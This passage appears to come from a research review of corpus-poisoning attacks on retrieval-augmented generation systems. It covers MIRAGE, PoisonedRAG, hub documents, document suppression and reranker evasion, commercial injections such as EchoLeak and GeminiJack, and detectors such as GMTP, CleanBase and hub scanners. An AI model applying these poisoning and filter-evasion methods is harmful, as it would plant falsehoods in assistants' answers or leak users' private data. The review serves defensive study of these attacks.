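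The stand-ins were still fairly close to their targets. Chen and colleagues used three retrievers, all general-purpose embedding models, and didn't test one that a company had fine-tuned on its own documents. In the main experiments, the stand-in generator and its target were both OpenAI models, although the attack also worked on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The generators are also old, with GPT-4o mini released in 2024 and the other two in 2025. Newer models may be better at weighing conflicting documents, but the only evidence on a stronger model comes from two demonstrations with GPT-5. Chen and colleagues published false reports on a website they controlled and added its address to the pages the model could consult. In an answer about sanctions, GPT-5 cited the site alongside the US Treasury and repeated a false legal detail. In an answer about a plane crash, it identified a contradiction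 between the site and Reuters but used the site's account, which cited invented official bulletins. Two selected examples can't show how often this would happen, and a real attacker would first have to get the page into the search results.

### Questions that are easy to guess

In some fields, people ask such standard questions that an attacker may not need a method as complex as MIRAGE. *On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a much simpler attack on medical question answering. The attacker copies a likely question into a document and adds the text they want the system to retrieve, much as in black-box PoisonedRAG.

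Xian and colleagues tested every combination of three medical corpora, three retrievers, five sets of questions and five kinds of added text, 225 in all. The added text included invented personal details and false statements about unrelated subjects. In nearly every combination, the planted document was among the top two results for 60% to 100% of questions. They call the attack "universal" because almost any added text works, although each document targets only one question.

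To explain why the added text does so little harm to retrieval, they compared embeddings before and after adding it. If $q$ is the question and $p$ the added text, the embedding of the two together is roughly

$$E(q \oplus p) \approx E(q) + v, \qquad v \cdot E(q) \approx 0$$

The added text moves the document at right angles to the question, which leaves their dot product almost unchanged:

$$E(q) \cdot E(q \oplus p) \approx E(q) \cdot E(q)$$

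The document therefore scores nearly as well as an exact copy of the question, and genuine documents score much lower. For BioASQ questions on Contriever, the average dot product was 4.4 between a question and itself but 1.02 between a question and the textbook passages retrieved for it. With cosine similarity, the added text would lower the document's score, but perhaps not below the scores of genuine documents. If $v$ had the same length as $E(q)$, the cosine would fall from 1 to 0.71, while the genuine passages averaged about 0.31.

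This explanation can't be complete. If it held exactly, the planted document would nearly always rank near the top, but on BioASQ with Contriever it reached the top two only about 60% of the time. Xian and colleagues checked the right-angle pattern on questions from MedQA, where the attack almost always succeeded. Those questions describe a patient at length and average 177 tokens, while BioASQ questions average 17. The added text therefore makes up much more of a document planted for a BioASQ question, and can probably change its meaning more.

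The attacker doesn't need the exact wording of users' questions. When Xian and colleagues had GPT-4 rephrase the questions, the average success rate on one corpus fell only from 91% to 85% across the three question sets they retested. They also had GPT-4 write 100 questions that doctors might commonly ask, and the attack reached a 92% success rate on those. But they seem to have used the same invented questions to build the documents and to test them, so the 92% doesn't show that doctors would ask similar questions. An attacker who can't see doctors' questions would need to know that.

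All these figures measure only retrieval. An invented phone number retrieved for a question about heart disease might not affect the answer, so the attack's practical harm depends on what the attacker adds.

### Imitating a document

An attacker can also avoid guessing users' questions by imitating a document that the retriever already returns for them. A planted text with nearly the same embedding as a popular document will appear in nearly the same results. Li and Lupart (2025), in *Unsupervised Corpus Poisoning Attacks in Continuous Space for Dense Retrieval*, use this approach to fill search results with text that is useless to readers. They call the attack unsupervised because the attacker optimises the text without any queries.

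The attacker starts with the target document's embeddings $e_d$, one for each token, and trains a small model $\varphi$ to alter them. A second model turns the altered embeddings back into words. The attacker minimises

$$L = \operatorname{mean}\big[(\varphi(e_d) - e_d)^2\big] - \min(L_{\text{CE}}, \lambda)$$

The first term keeps the new embeddings close to the old ones. The second rewards words that differ from the originals, as measured by the cross-entropy $L_{\text{CE}}$. Without the cap $\lambda$, this reward could grow without limit and push the text away from its target.

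This method is faster than Phantom and similar attacks because it adjusts the whole text at once instead of replacing one token at a time. It took about two minutes per document on Natural Questions, compared with nearly ten for a fast version of HotFlip. But its texts were less effective, entering the top ten for 49% of Natural Questions queries on the retriever SimLM, compared with 77% for HotFlip's.

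Li and Lupart count an attack as successful on a query if the planted text outranks at least one relevant document. On one collection, the success rate was 98%, but queries there have an average of 95 relevant documents, so outranking one of them is easy. On Natural Questions, where most queries have only one relevant document, the rate was 42%.

These tests also give the attacker some help. The researchers ran a real query, imitated the top-ranked document, and checked whether the imitation appeared for the same query, so the attacker knows which document the query retrieves without seeing the query itself. In a second test, the attacker divided the corpus into clusters and imitated the document nearest the centre of each, which requires no search results. Success generally rose with the number of planted texts. On a collection of debate arguments, planting texts equal to 0.01% of the corpus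 achieved a high success rate, although queries there also have many relevant documents.

Unlike MIRAGE, the basic method needs white-box access to the retriever, and its planted text makes no false claim for the generator to repeat. In a RAG system, the nonsense text would probably make answers worse by taking up places that useful documents would have filled. Li and Lupart measured only the search results.

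### Making a document disappear

An attacker can also change answers by hiding a true document. *Someone Hid It!* (Li, Cao and colleagues, 2026) considers an attacker who can make small edits to a page, such as a Wikipedia contributor or a person replying in a forum thread. The attacker adds about ten tokens so that retrievers no longer match the page with questions about its subject. Unlike most poisoning attacks, this one requires editing an existing document.

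The attacker doesn't know the questions here either, so the edited document has to be dissimilar to all the likely ones. If $\mathcal{X}$ is the set of texts on the document's subject and $g$ is a stand-in retriever's embedding function, the attacker looks for the edited document $d'$ that solves

$$\min_{d'}\; \max_{x \in \mathcal{X}}\; \cos\big(g(d'), g(x)\big)$$

The inner maximum finds the text most similar to the document, and so most likely to retrieve it. The outer minimum chooses added tokens that make even this text a poor match. In practice, a language model writes some likely questions, and the attacker alternates between changing the added tokens to move the document away from the questions and changing the questions to move them back toward it. This makes it harder to retrieve the document by rewording a question.

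Li and colleagues edited every correct document in four collections (economics, psychology, biology and robotics) and tested seven retrievers. The table shows the average share of correct documents that four of these retrievers placed in their top 50.

| Retriever | Before the edits | After the edits |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen1.5-7B-Instruct | 44.2% | 37.5% |
| E5-Mistral-7B | 39.6% | 35.4% |
| EmbeddingGemma-300M | 41.9% | 39.9% |
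| Qwen3-Embedding-0.6B | 33.3% | 32.9% |

The effect is modest even on the first retriever, with a net loss of about 15% of the correct documents that the system would otherwise have found. That retriever is a larger model from the same family as the stand-in, Qwen1.5-4B, which probably helped the attack. The attack hardly worked on Qwen3-Embedding. Li and colleagues suggest that its developers may have trained it to resist such edits, but they have no direct evidence.

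A second measurement helps explain why the effect is small. Li and colleagues looked at the edits that made a document less similar to its question on the stand-in. Depending on the collection, between 59% and 80% of these edits also lowered the similarity on the victim. But the drop was at least 0.05 in less than 8% of cases, and a smaller drop would often be too little to push a document out of the results.

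When the researchers asked a language model to write text that would hide a document, adding that text made the document easier to find on average, presumably because the model wrote about the document's subject. On Qwen1.5-7B, the share of correct documents in the top 50 rose from 44% to 49%.

Suppressing a document is less reliable than planting a false one, but it leaves a defender much less to examine. A successful MIRAGE attack puts the false document in the generator's context, where someone can compare it with other sources or trace its origin. When suppression succeeds, the context contains only genuine documents, which may all be accurate. For example, the answer might omit a drug's side effects because the page describing them never reached the generator. A defence that examines retrieved documents can't detect this, since the altered page isn't among them.

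A reranker can't restore the page either, because it only reorders what the first search returns. Li and colleagues tested two combinations of retriever and reranker on the four collections, passing 25, 50 or 100 documents to the reranker. The edits lowered the quality of the final ranking in 23 of the 24 cases, though usually only slightly.

The main evidence of the attack is a few out-of-place words in the edited page and the page's edit history. A defender could also notice that the page no longer appears for questions it used to answer. That wouldn't prove an attack, since ordinary edits might accidentally have a similar effect, as Li and colleagues point out.

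## How well do these attacks work in realistic systems?

Researchers have mostly tested these attacks on short factual questions, with a single dense retriever (one that compares embeddings) and a corpus that contains little correct text about each question. A company's files may contain many documents that agree with one another, and the system that searches them may also use keyword search or a reranker. The attacker may also know only part of the query, or be competing with others who want a different answer.

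### More correct documents

*Benchmarking Poisoning Attacks against Retrieval-Augmented Generation* compares 13 attacks on five datasets, then repeats the tests on two expanded versions of the corpus, one with five extra correct texts for each target question and one with thirty. The system retrieves five texts by cosine similarity, and GPT-4o mini writes the answer. The table shows the share of all 100 target questions that got the attacker's answer, which for AgentPoison is a refusal.

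| Attack | Dataset | Original corpus | Five correct texts added | Thirty added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Natural Questions | 62% | 11% | 3% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | MS MARCO | 81% | 30% | 8% |
| Injected instruction, black-box | Natural Questions | 94% | 16% | 8% |
| Injected instruction, black-box | MS MARCO | 90% | 33% | 10% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | Natural Questions | 88% | 50% | 20% |
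| CorruptRAG-AK | MS MARCO | 96% | 66% | 44% |
| AgentPoison | Natural Questions | 99% | 5% | 3% |

Even without an attack, the system usually retrieved only one text supporting the correct answer from the original Natural Questions corpus, so the planted texts had little competition. Adding correct texts pushed some planted texts out of the top five and made the rest less effective. With five correct texts added, about half of the texts retrieved for Natural Questions queries still came from PoisonedRAG, but the attack succeeded for only 11% of queries. CorruptRAG-AK withstood the added texts best, probably because each of its planted texts was written to be persuasive enough to work alone.

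These drops probably overstate how much protection an ordinary corpus gives. A language model wrote the added texts, and each begins with the exact target question, as black-box PoisonedRAG's texts do. Few genuine documents other than FAQs start that way. MIRAGE's documents, once retrieved, still swayed most answers when the corpus contained five correct versions of the source.

The AgentPoison result is even harder to apply to real systems. Its target queries contain the trigger, so the correct texts that begin with those queries probably contain it too. In a real system, no legitimate document would include AgentPoison's unusual trigger phrase.

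The attacker's choice of model also affects how often an attack succeeds. PoisonedRAG's success rate on the original Natural Questions corpus rose from 62% to 84% when GPT-4.1 wrote the false passages instead of GPT-4o mini.

The results of two other trigger-based attacks, Phantom and BadRAG, depended heavily on the similarity measure. With cosine similarity, Phantom caused no refusals on Natural Questions, HotpotQA or MS MARCO, while BadRAG caused refusals for 35%, 30% and 6% of queries. With the dot product, Phantom caused refusals for 97% of queries on all three datasets, and BadRAG for between 72% and 81%. Cosine similarity removes the advantage of a long vector, so an operator who uses it may already be blocking attacks like these, although GASLITE works with either measure.

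The benchmark also covers conversations in which the last question depends on earlier ones and the system rewrites it before searching. Attacks built for the original question worked less well here because the rewritten query matched the planted text less closely. They were also less effective against FLARE, a system that searches only when the model gives its own answer a low probability. Many current products let the model decide whether to search, so poison about a well-known fact may never be retrieved, and recent or obscure subjects are probably easier targets.

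### Adding a reranker

In *Reranker Helps, but Not Enough*, Yang, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested how well attacks work when a reranker chooses the final documents. For each of 500 questions, they planted five texts, retrieved 100 candidates with Contriever, and had a reranker pick the best five. The table shows attack success over all Natural Questions queries for two rerankers, MiniLM and ELECTRA, with Llama 3 8B as the generator.

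| Attack | No reranker | MiniLM | ELECTRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| False passage alone | 37.0% | 27.6% | 30.2% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 72.6% | 34.8% | 31.6% |
| CorruptRAG-AK | 85.0% | 27.2% | 27.4% |
| Injected instruction | 67.2% | 2.4% | 4.6% |

The reranker nearly eliminated the injected instructions but had much less effect on plain false passages. A reranker processes the query and the document together, so it can detect that an instruction doesn't answer the question, but a false passage appears to answer it.

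Two features of the test favour the defender. The team fine-tuned each reranker on 1,000 other questions from the same dataset. They also added the target question to every candidate before reranking, which cancels the advantage of a planted text that already contains the question. Some of the drop therefore comes from this step, which an ordinary system might not take.

The protection was also much weaker against an attacker who expected a reranker. When Yang and colleagues wrote false passages with a reranker in mind, the attack succeeded for 63% of Natural Questions queries on MiniLM if the attacker had no access to the reranker, and for 72% if the attacker did. A single planted document was enough for 59% of queries.

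The version without access to the reranker succeeded for 76% of queries when the system retrieved 40 candidates before reranking and 63% when it retrieved 100, presumably because the larger pool contained more good unpoisoned passages. Replacing Contriever with the keyword method BM25 lowered the success rate of the version with access to the reranker from 72% to 49% on Natural Questions, but only from 73% to 68% on HotpotQA.

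### Knowing only part of the query

Most of these attackers know the whole query. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (Sung, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested attackers who know only a few of its words. The study used two small collections, SciFact (5,183 documents about scientific claims) and NFCorpus (3,633 documents about health). Its hybrid retriever combined BM25 with an older method of representing meaning as vectors. For each query, the researchers planted five documents containing two or four randomly chosen keywords from the query and some unrelated text.

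Each cell in the table shows the average share of the query's keywords that the attacker knew, followed by the retrieval success rate for the top ten.

| Queries | Average keywords | Two keywords known | Four keywords known |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, eight or more keywords | 10.6 | 20% → 39.5% | 40% → 89.5% |
| SciFact, all | 8.3 | 28% → 50.7% | 55% → 94.0% |
| NFCorpus, all | 2.5 | 81% → 84.8% | 97% → 90.1% |

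NFCorpus is a weaker test of partial knowledge than SciFact, despite its alarming figures, because its queries are so short that two words are often the whole query. In SciFact's longer queries, four words out of about ten were nearly always enough for the attack to succeed, so an attacker who knows a field's vocabulary could often succeed without seeing any users' questions.

The small collections make this easier, since a corpus of millions would contain many more genuine documents with the same four words. Sung and colleagues also measured only retrieval. Even when the planted documents contained the full query, the top ten still included a relevant genuine document for 55% of SciFact queries, compared with 66% before the attack, so a generator would often have received both planted and genuine documents.

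### What changes for a hub

None of these tests of rerankers and hybrid search involved a hub. The way hybrid search combines its results suggests that a hub would have more difficulty than a document about one subject. Sung and colleagues use reciprocal rank fusion, which scores a document by its rank $r_i$ in each search:

$$S(d) = \sum_i \frac{1}{60 + r_i(d)}$$

A document gets no score from a list it is missing from. Suppose a hub ranks first in the embedding search but shares no words with the query, so the keyword search doesn't return it. Its score is 1/61, or 0.0164. A document ranked 50th in both searches scores 2/110, or 0.0182, and ranks above it. The hub can still reach the top ten if few documents appear in both lists. A false document about the right subject can get there more easily because it naturally shares many words with the query.

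If a system uses a reranker, a hub only has to be among perhaps 100 candidates in the first stage instead of the top five, so it can get through with lower similarity and for more queries. But the reranker then compares the hub's text with each query. *Adversarial Hubness Detector* (Habler, Narajala and colleagues, 2026) points out that hubs score highly on similarity even though their content often has little to do with the query. A good reranker should therefore reject most of them, though this still needs testing.

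The difference is smaller for a hub limited to one subject, such as medical advice, because it can contain the subject's vocabulary and relevant information. Texts like those in UniC-RAG, which each cover a few similar queries, may also have an advantage over a single universal document. MIRAGE's documents are nearly the opposite of a universal hub, which may be why a reranker or keyword search hardly affected their retrieval.

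### Several attackers at once

More than one attacker may try to manipulate the answer to the same question. For example, two companies might each want an assistant to recommend their own product. In *Uncovering Competing Poisoning Attacks in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, Chen and colleagues simulated contests between two to seven attackers who each wanted a different wrong answer to the same question. They rotated the wrong answers among the attackers so that no attacker benefited from having a more plausible one.

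| Attack | Success alone | Success against rivals |
|---|---|---|
| GASLITE | 87.2% | 57.7% |
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 84.2% | 12.3% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | 73.8% | 7.6% |
| Corpus poisoning | 41.4% | 6.2% |

GASLITE and white-box PoisonedRAG were almost equally successful alone but far apart in competition. The team summarised each attack's strength as a number $\theta$, fitted so that the probability of attack $i$ beating attack $j$ is

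$$P(i \succ j) = \frac{e^{\theta_i}}{e^{\theta_i} + e^{\theta_j}}$$

GASLITE's value is 1.69 and white-box PoisonedRAG's is 0.11, which gives GASLITE an 83% chance of beating PoisonedRAG. Most of this advantage seems to come from retrieval. Nearly all of GASLITE's texts were still retrieved when they competed with other attackers' texts, while most of PoisonedRAG's were pushed out. A text that scores only slightly higher than legitimate documents may still rank below another attacker's text.

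The ranking of attacks can also change with the number of competing attackers. Corpus poisoning was much less successful than both versions of PoisonedRAG when each attack was used alone, but it beat both in contests between two attackers. In the larger simulation, it ranked below both again.

When attackers compete, each attack becomes less reliable, but the user may not be any safer because another attacker's answer may win. Poisoned documents can also be retrieved for queries they weren't meant to target. When Sung and colleagues planted documents for every NFCorpus query at once, one of their retrievers returned a query's own poisoned documents 81% of the time and at least one poisoned document 97% of the time. This was an extreme test, though, because poisoned documents made up 31% of the corpus.

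### Demonstrations on workplace assistants

Security companies have shown that some of these attacks work on commercial products, although they haven't published success rates that could be compared with the experiments above.

The simplest demonstration is *RAG Poisoning*, which the security company Zenity published in August 2024. The researchers played an employee who shared one Word file with a colleague in the same organisation. The file falsely stated who would be Microsoft's next chief executive, and Microsoft Copilot repeated the claim when the colleague asked about it. Copilot's search had included the file automatically, even though he hadn't opened or accepted it.

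Like PoisonedRAG, this attack targets one known question. It was also fairly easy to trace, since Copilot cited the file and the file showed its author's name. Zenity Labs doesn't report any response from Microsoft.

EchoLeak, which Aim Security disclosed in June 2025, is much closer to a query-agnostic attack. An outsider could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak private information from its context by emailing an employee. The email's instructions to the model got past Microsoft's filter for such text. The employee didn't have to click on anything, but did have to ask Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the email.

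*Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025) explains how the team made retrieval more likely. A short email would occupy only one point in the embedding space and match few questions, so the team wrote a long email on many workplace subjects. The search system would split it into chunks with separate embeddings, and ordinary questions about any of those subjects, such as employee leave, could then retrieve the instructions.

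The researchers made the email match many queries by repeating the same instructions alongside many subjects, whereas a hub is a single text placed near the centre of many queries. Their method requires no access to the retriever, and each chunk can match a subject closely. Ravia reports that Copilot retrieved the email for questions on various topics, but doesn't say how often. The team didn't know which embedding model Copilot used.

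Microsoft took about five months to fix the Copilot flaw. Goldman (2025), in *New Microsoft Copilot flaw signals broader risk of AI agents being hacked*, reports that Aim Security found it in January 2025, Microsoft tried a first fix in April, and more problems emerged in May. Microsoft said that no customers were affected. SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot 'zero-click' vulnerability enabled data exfiltration* reports that Microsoft also said nobody had exploited the flaw in the wild. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*, call it the first "real-world" exploit of its kind, but "real-world" here refers to a real product, not a criminal attack.

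GeminiJack was a similar flaw in Google's Gemini Enterprise and Vertex AI Search. Researchers at Noma Security found that instructions hidden in a shared document, calendar invitation or email could make the assistant leak company data. Security Affairs' *GeminiJack zero-click flaw in Gemini Enterprise allowed corporate data exfiltration* gives "show me our budgets" as an example of a search that would retrieve the planted text. The attack therefore relied on ordinary questions about a subject and needed no special trigger. It is unclear how many subjects one document could cover.

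According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Fixes Zero Click Gemini Enterprise Flaw That Exposed Corporate Data*, Noma found the GeminiJack flaw in June 2025 and told Google the same day, and Google has since patched it. GeminiJack was also a researchers' demonstration, and OECD's *Google GeminiJack AI Vulnerability Exposes Corporate Data* (2025) classes it as a hazard rather than an incident because no actual harm was reported.

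Habler and colleagues cite the Zenity and GeminiJack demonstrations as evidence that retrieval poisoning is a practical threat. The demonstrations support that broader claim, but neither shows that a hub works in a commercial product, because Zenity's file answered one question and the published GeminiJack example is a search about budgets.

Other flaws in the same assistants don't involve a poisoned corpus. In SearchLeak, a Copilot flaw described by the Cloud Security Alliance, the victim clicks a link that puts the attacker's instructions into the prompt. Microsoft (2026) warns about attacks on an assistant's memory, and searching the company's documents for poisoned text might not reveal these attacks.

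### Content planted for AI search

People are already planting content on the open web to influence AI answers. The clearest commercial example comes from China, where some marketing firms publish false reviews and invent experts so that AI assistants will recommend their clients' products. Beijing Youth Daily's *一则AI推荐答案背后的信息博弈* (2026) reports that AI platforms recommended a smart bracelet that didn't exist. The bracelet may have been a test, since nobody could buy it, but firms do sell this service and continued to after it was publicly exposed in March 2026.

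These campaigns target a topic, so the firm and its client don't need to know exactly what a customer will type. They choose keywords and likely questions, such as which smart bracelet to buy, and ask the AI those questions before and after publishing the content. An expert quoted by the newspaper says a claim can look like a consensus when it is repeated often, in a standard format and apparently by many sources. Here the attacker supplies most of the documents that agree, which is the reverse of the benchmark's result.

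Other campaigns try to spread a single false claim. AdNews' *Poison groups are ‘lobotomising’ AI systems* (2026) describes a Reddit group with 46,000 followers that discusses ways to feed false information to AI systems. Such groups once got DuckDuckGo's AI search summary to state falsely that Donald Trump had died of rabies. Only people searching for news about Trump's health or death would be likely to see that claim.

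*AI Search Tools Cited A Made-Up Concept Within A Week, Paper Finds* (Southern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers posted about an invented concept on sites that AI search tools often cite. Four tools cited the concept within a week, but posts on other topics mostly had no such effect. The invented concept's success fits the benchmark's finding, because there were no honest documents about it to compete with the planted posts. However, hardly anyone would ask about a concept they had never heard of, so almost no users would be exposed to the posts.

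Attacks that use posts about real subjects can still work. Antipov (2026), in *Как обмануть ChatGPT короткой фразой c Reddit?*, reports on Cornell University research in which a short phrase on Reddit could mislead ChatGPT's search. The phrase would affect answers only to questions that led the system to that page, but a popular discussion might appear for many questions.

Google has extended its spam policies to cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search engine. *Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) cites a Cornell Tech paper on why such manipulation is hard to stop at its source.

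None of these cases involved a hidden trigger like AgentPoison's, and none of the campaigns is known to have used a document built, like Phantom's, to stay out of the results for queries without a trigger. This is weak evidence that such attacks aren't happening, since a document retrieved only when a query contains a rare phrase could go unnoticed for a long time. There is very little public evidence of trigger-based attacks on RAG systems outside research, too little to estimate how common they are.

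## Can poisoned documents be found before anyone asks a question?

An operator can check documents as they arrive, or scan an existing corpus, without waiting for a user to retrieve something harmful. Some poisoned documents contain strange text. Others read normally but have unusual embeddings, or lie close to near-copies that the same attacker planted. A single well-written document about one subject may have none of these features, which makes it hard to detect.

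### Strange wording

Attackers who use gradients choose tokens for their effect on the embedding, so the result is often gibberish. A perplexity filter looks for gibberish by having a language model predict each token from the ones before it. For a document with tokens $t_1, \dots, t_n$, the perplexity is

$$\text{PPL}(d) = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{n} p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1})\right)^{-1/n}$$

Perplexity is 10 if the model gives every token a probability of one in ten, and 1,000 if it gives every token a probability of one in a thousand. The filter rejects documents whose perplexity is above a chosen cut-off.

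Chen and colleagues measured perplexity on a logarithmic scale for MIRAGE and six other attacks on biomedical questions. The median was about 1 for both genuine documents and those from MIRAGE, so no cut-off could separate them. The median was close to 5 for GCG, which uses gradients to build a string that forces the attacker's answer.

They also had GPT-4o mini classify documents as genuine or poisoned. The table shows the share of poisoned documents it caught and how often each attack's document entered the top five.

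| Attack | How the attacker makes the text | Retrieved | Caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | Gradient search for a string that forces the answer | 0% | 100% |
| DIGA | Repeated random changes, keeping the best versions | 0.8% | 100% |
| Corpus poisoning | Gradient search for a string that matches the questions | 66.0% | 86.4% |
| Injected instruction | A plain command to give the false answer | 59.6% | 27.6% |
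| MIRAGE | A language model rewrites a genuine document | 75.7% | 2.6% |
| PoisonedRAG, black-box | Likely questions followed by a false passage | 69.6% | 1.1% |
| PARADOX | A language model writes a false document | 38.8% | 0.6% |

The classifier never flagged a genuine document, but among the attacks whose documents the retriever often returned, it reliably caught only one. It always caught two other attacks, but the retriever rarely returned their documents.

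In this test, detection depended on how fluent the poisoned documents were rather than on how broad a range of questions they targeted. Chen and colleagues built all seven attacks from the same invented questions, so corpus poisoning and MIRAGE targeted equally broad ranges, yet the classifier caught 86.4% of the corpus-poisoning documents and only 2.6% of MIRAGE's. Avoiding detection didn't require MIRAGE's elaborate rewriting, since the classifier missed PoisonedRAG's much cruder documents slightly more often.

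A newer classifier might do better than GPT-4o mini. Chen and colleagues used a newer model, GPT-5 mini, to judge the system's answers and to rank the seven attacks' documents by how natural they sounded, but they didn't report using it to detect poison. In the naturalness ranking, where 7 is best, MIRAGE averaged 5.6 and corpus poisoning 2.3. This shows that GPT-5 mini could pick out clumsy text, but not whether it would have flagged MIRAGE's documents as poisoned. A stronger model might catch false claims by checking facts instead of style, but that wouldn't help much with recent events or a company's private figures.

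A detector's success can also depend on the corpus. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) reports that detectors based on keywords and on meaning were nearly perfect on FEVER, a Wikipedia-based fact-checking dataset, but close to random guessing on posts from a security forum. Legitimate posts about hacking presumably contain many of the words that would look suspicious in an encyclopedia.

### Words that do too much of the matching

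A long document can hide a short optimised string from a perplexity filter, because the ordinary text around it lowers the average. Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safeguarding RAG Pipelines with GMTP*, examine only the tokens that contribute most to the match between a document and a query. For each token $t$ with embedding $e_t$, they calculate how strongly a small change to it would affect the similarity score:

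$$g_t = \lVert \nabla_{e_t}\, \text{sim}(E(q), E(d)) \rVert$$

GMTP keeps up to ten tokens with the highest values, hides each in turn, and has the language model BERT predict the missing token from the surrounding text. The document's score is the average probability that BERT gives to the five least predictable tokens. On Natural Questions, the score averaged about 29% for relevant documents and 0.02% for PoisonedRAG's. The cut-off is a tenth of the average for known relevant documents, or roughly 3% here.

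Kim and colleagues compared GMTP with a perplexity filter on three attacks, using the retriever DPR. The gradient-based version of PoisonedRAG generated that attack's documents. In Adversarial Decoding, a language model proposes words, and the attacker keeps those that read naturally and match queries containing the trigger "iPhone". The table shows the share of retrieved poisoned documents that each filter removed across three datasets.

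| Attack | Perplexity | GMTP |
|---|---|---|
| PoisonedRAG, white-box | 99.6–100% | 99.9–100% |
| Phantom | 100% | 100% |
| Adversarial Decoding | 21–62% | 100% |

Adversarial Decoding partly evaded the perplexity filter but was less effective than Phantom at causing refusals. With no defence, it made the system refuse 10% to 21% of queries, compared with 24% to 60% for Phantom. Its words still had to match the query unusually well, and they were almost as hard for BERT to predict as gibberish.

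GMTP also removes some legitimate documents, such as those that match a query through a rare name. On MS MARCO, a standard measure of ranking quality fell by 23% to 33% when there was no attack.

The method also needs a query, so Kim and colleagues run it on documents the system has already retrieved. A defender could run it earlier with sample queries, but the optimised tokens in a Phantom document might not stand out unless a sample query contained the trigger. Kim and colleagues added the trigger to their test queries.

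The GMTP paper doesn't test the method on naturally written false documents, and warns that it may struggle with them. The paper suggests that attackers who don't optimise their text can't be sure the retriever will return it. MIRAGE weakens that reassurance because it optimises documents by rewriting whole passages, without forcing in odd tokens, and retrievers do return them.

### Groups of near-copies

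Many attackers plant several documents for the same question to fill more of the top-k. *CleanBase* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) looks for these groups before the corpus goes into use. It links each document to its ten nearest neighbours and keeps only the links with a similarity more than 2.5 standard deviations above the average. It flags any group of three or more documents that are all linked to one another.

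The method uses no queries, so it can find a trigger-based document without needing the trigger. Jin and colleagues compared it with PromptGuard and DataSentinel, which look for injected instructions in one document at a time. The table shows averages over six datasets.

| Detector | Honest documents flagged | PoisonedRAG, black-box, caught | PoisonedRAG, white-box, caught | GASLITE caught | Phantom caught |
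|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard | 27.9% | 64.4% | 55.2% | 96.2% | 70.6% |
| DataSentinel | 0.4% | 1.6% | 2.8% | 48.0% | 0.8% |
| CleanBase | 1.6–1.9% | 94.3% | 65.8% | 100% | 83.5% |

PromptGuard caught a fair share of the poisoned documents from every attack, but only by flagging more than a quarter of the benign ones. DataSentinel rarely flagged a benign document but missed nearly all the poisoned ones except GASLITE's. Both did better on attacks that contain an explicit command, which PoisonedRAG doesn't need.

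Even with a low error rate, CleanBase flags many legitimate documents in a large corpus. On Natural Questions, it flagged 1.8% of 2.68 million legitimate passages, or about 48,000. Jin and colleagues found that deleting them hardly affected the answers, because other passages contained the same information. That may not hold for a company whose near-identical documents are different versions of a contract, because the differences between them matter.

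An attacker can avoid CleanBase by planting only one or two documents. Jin and colleagues argue that this makes the attack less successful, which is true of attacks that work by outnumbering the legitimate documents. But MIRAGE misled the system in 59% of its biomedical trials with a single document, and Phantom was also designed to work with one.

### Scanning for hubs

A document built to be retrieved for many unrelated queries has to lie near the centre of their embeddings, even if its text reads naturally. A defender can look for such a document by running many queries and counting how often each document comes up. Habler and colleagues at Cisco built a scanner that runs 10,000 queries and records the top 20 documents for each, giving more weight to higher ranks. It can use real queries, but in the main tests half the queries were randomly chosen items from the collection and half were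 the centres of clusters of items.

The scanner then measures how unusual each document's hit rate $h_d$ is. An ordinary z-score, which divides the distance from the mean by the standard deviation, works badly because a hub raises both. The scanner uses the median and the median absolute deviation (MAD), the typical distance from the median, instead. In the usual form,

$$z_d = \frac{h_d - \text{median}(h)}{1.4826 \times \text{MAD}(h)}$$

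Suppose five documents have hit rates of 0.2%, 0.3%, 0.4%, 0.5% and 40%. The last has a robust z-score of 267 but an ordinary z-score of only 2, because its hit rate raises the standard deviation to nearly 16 percentage points.

A popular document on a common subject can have a high hit rate too, so the scanner also measures how widely the hits are spread. It sorts the queries into $C$ clusters by meaning and calculates the entropy of the document's hits, where $p_c$ is the share that come from cluster $c$:

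$$H_d = -\frac{1}{\log C}\sum_{c=1}^{C} p_c \log p_c$$

The result is 0 if all the hits come from one cluster and 1 if they are spread evenly over all clusters. Hubs that Habler and colleagues built for unrelated queries averaged 0.92, and those built for one topic averaged 0.06.

A third check adds random noise to the queries and counts the hits again. Habler and colleagues treat a steady count as a sign of a hub, and the hubs they built with gradients lost less than 4% of their hits. But hubs they made by averaging document embeddings lost up to 68%, so a defender relying on this check alone would miss them.

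### How many documents someone has to read

Habler and colleagues tested the scanner with an alert budget, the share of the collection that a person is willing to review. The scanner sends that person the documents with the highest combined scores.

| Collection | Items | Planted hubs | Alert budget | Items reviewed | Hubs found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Food-101 (images) | 5,010 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 |
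| Food-101 (images) | 5,010 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 |
| MS-COCO (images) | 5,008 | 10 | 0.2% | 10 | 9 |
| MS-COCO (images) | 5,008 | 10 | 0.4% | 20 | 10 |
| FiQA (financial text) | 5,005 | 5 | 0.1% | 5 | 5 |

The scanner found 90% of the image hubs with a 0.2% budget and all of them with 0.4%. These results are good, but the test was small. Only five of the 25 hubs were in a text collection, and Habler and colleagues created the hubs directly as vectors, without finding a picture or passage that would produce them. Real text usually can't get quite as close to the centre, so its hit rate may be lower.

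A percentage budget also requires more review time as the corpus grows. For a million documents, 0.2% is 2,000 alerts, which would take about 67 hours to review at two minutes each. If the corpus contained ten hubs, at least 1,990 of those alerts would be false.

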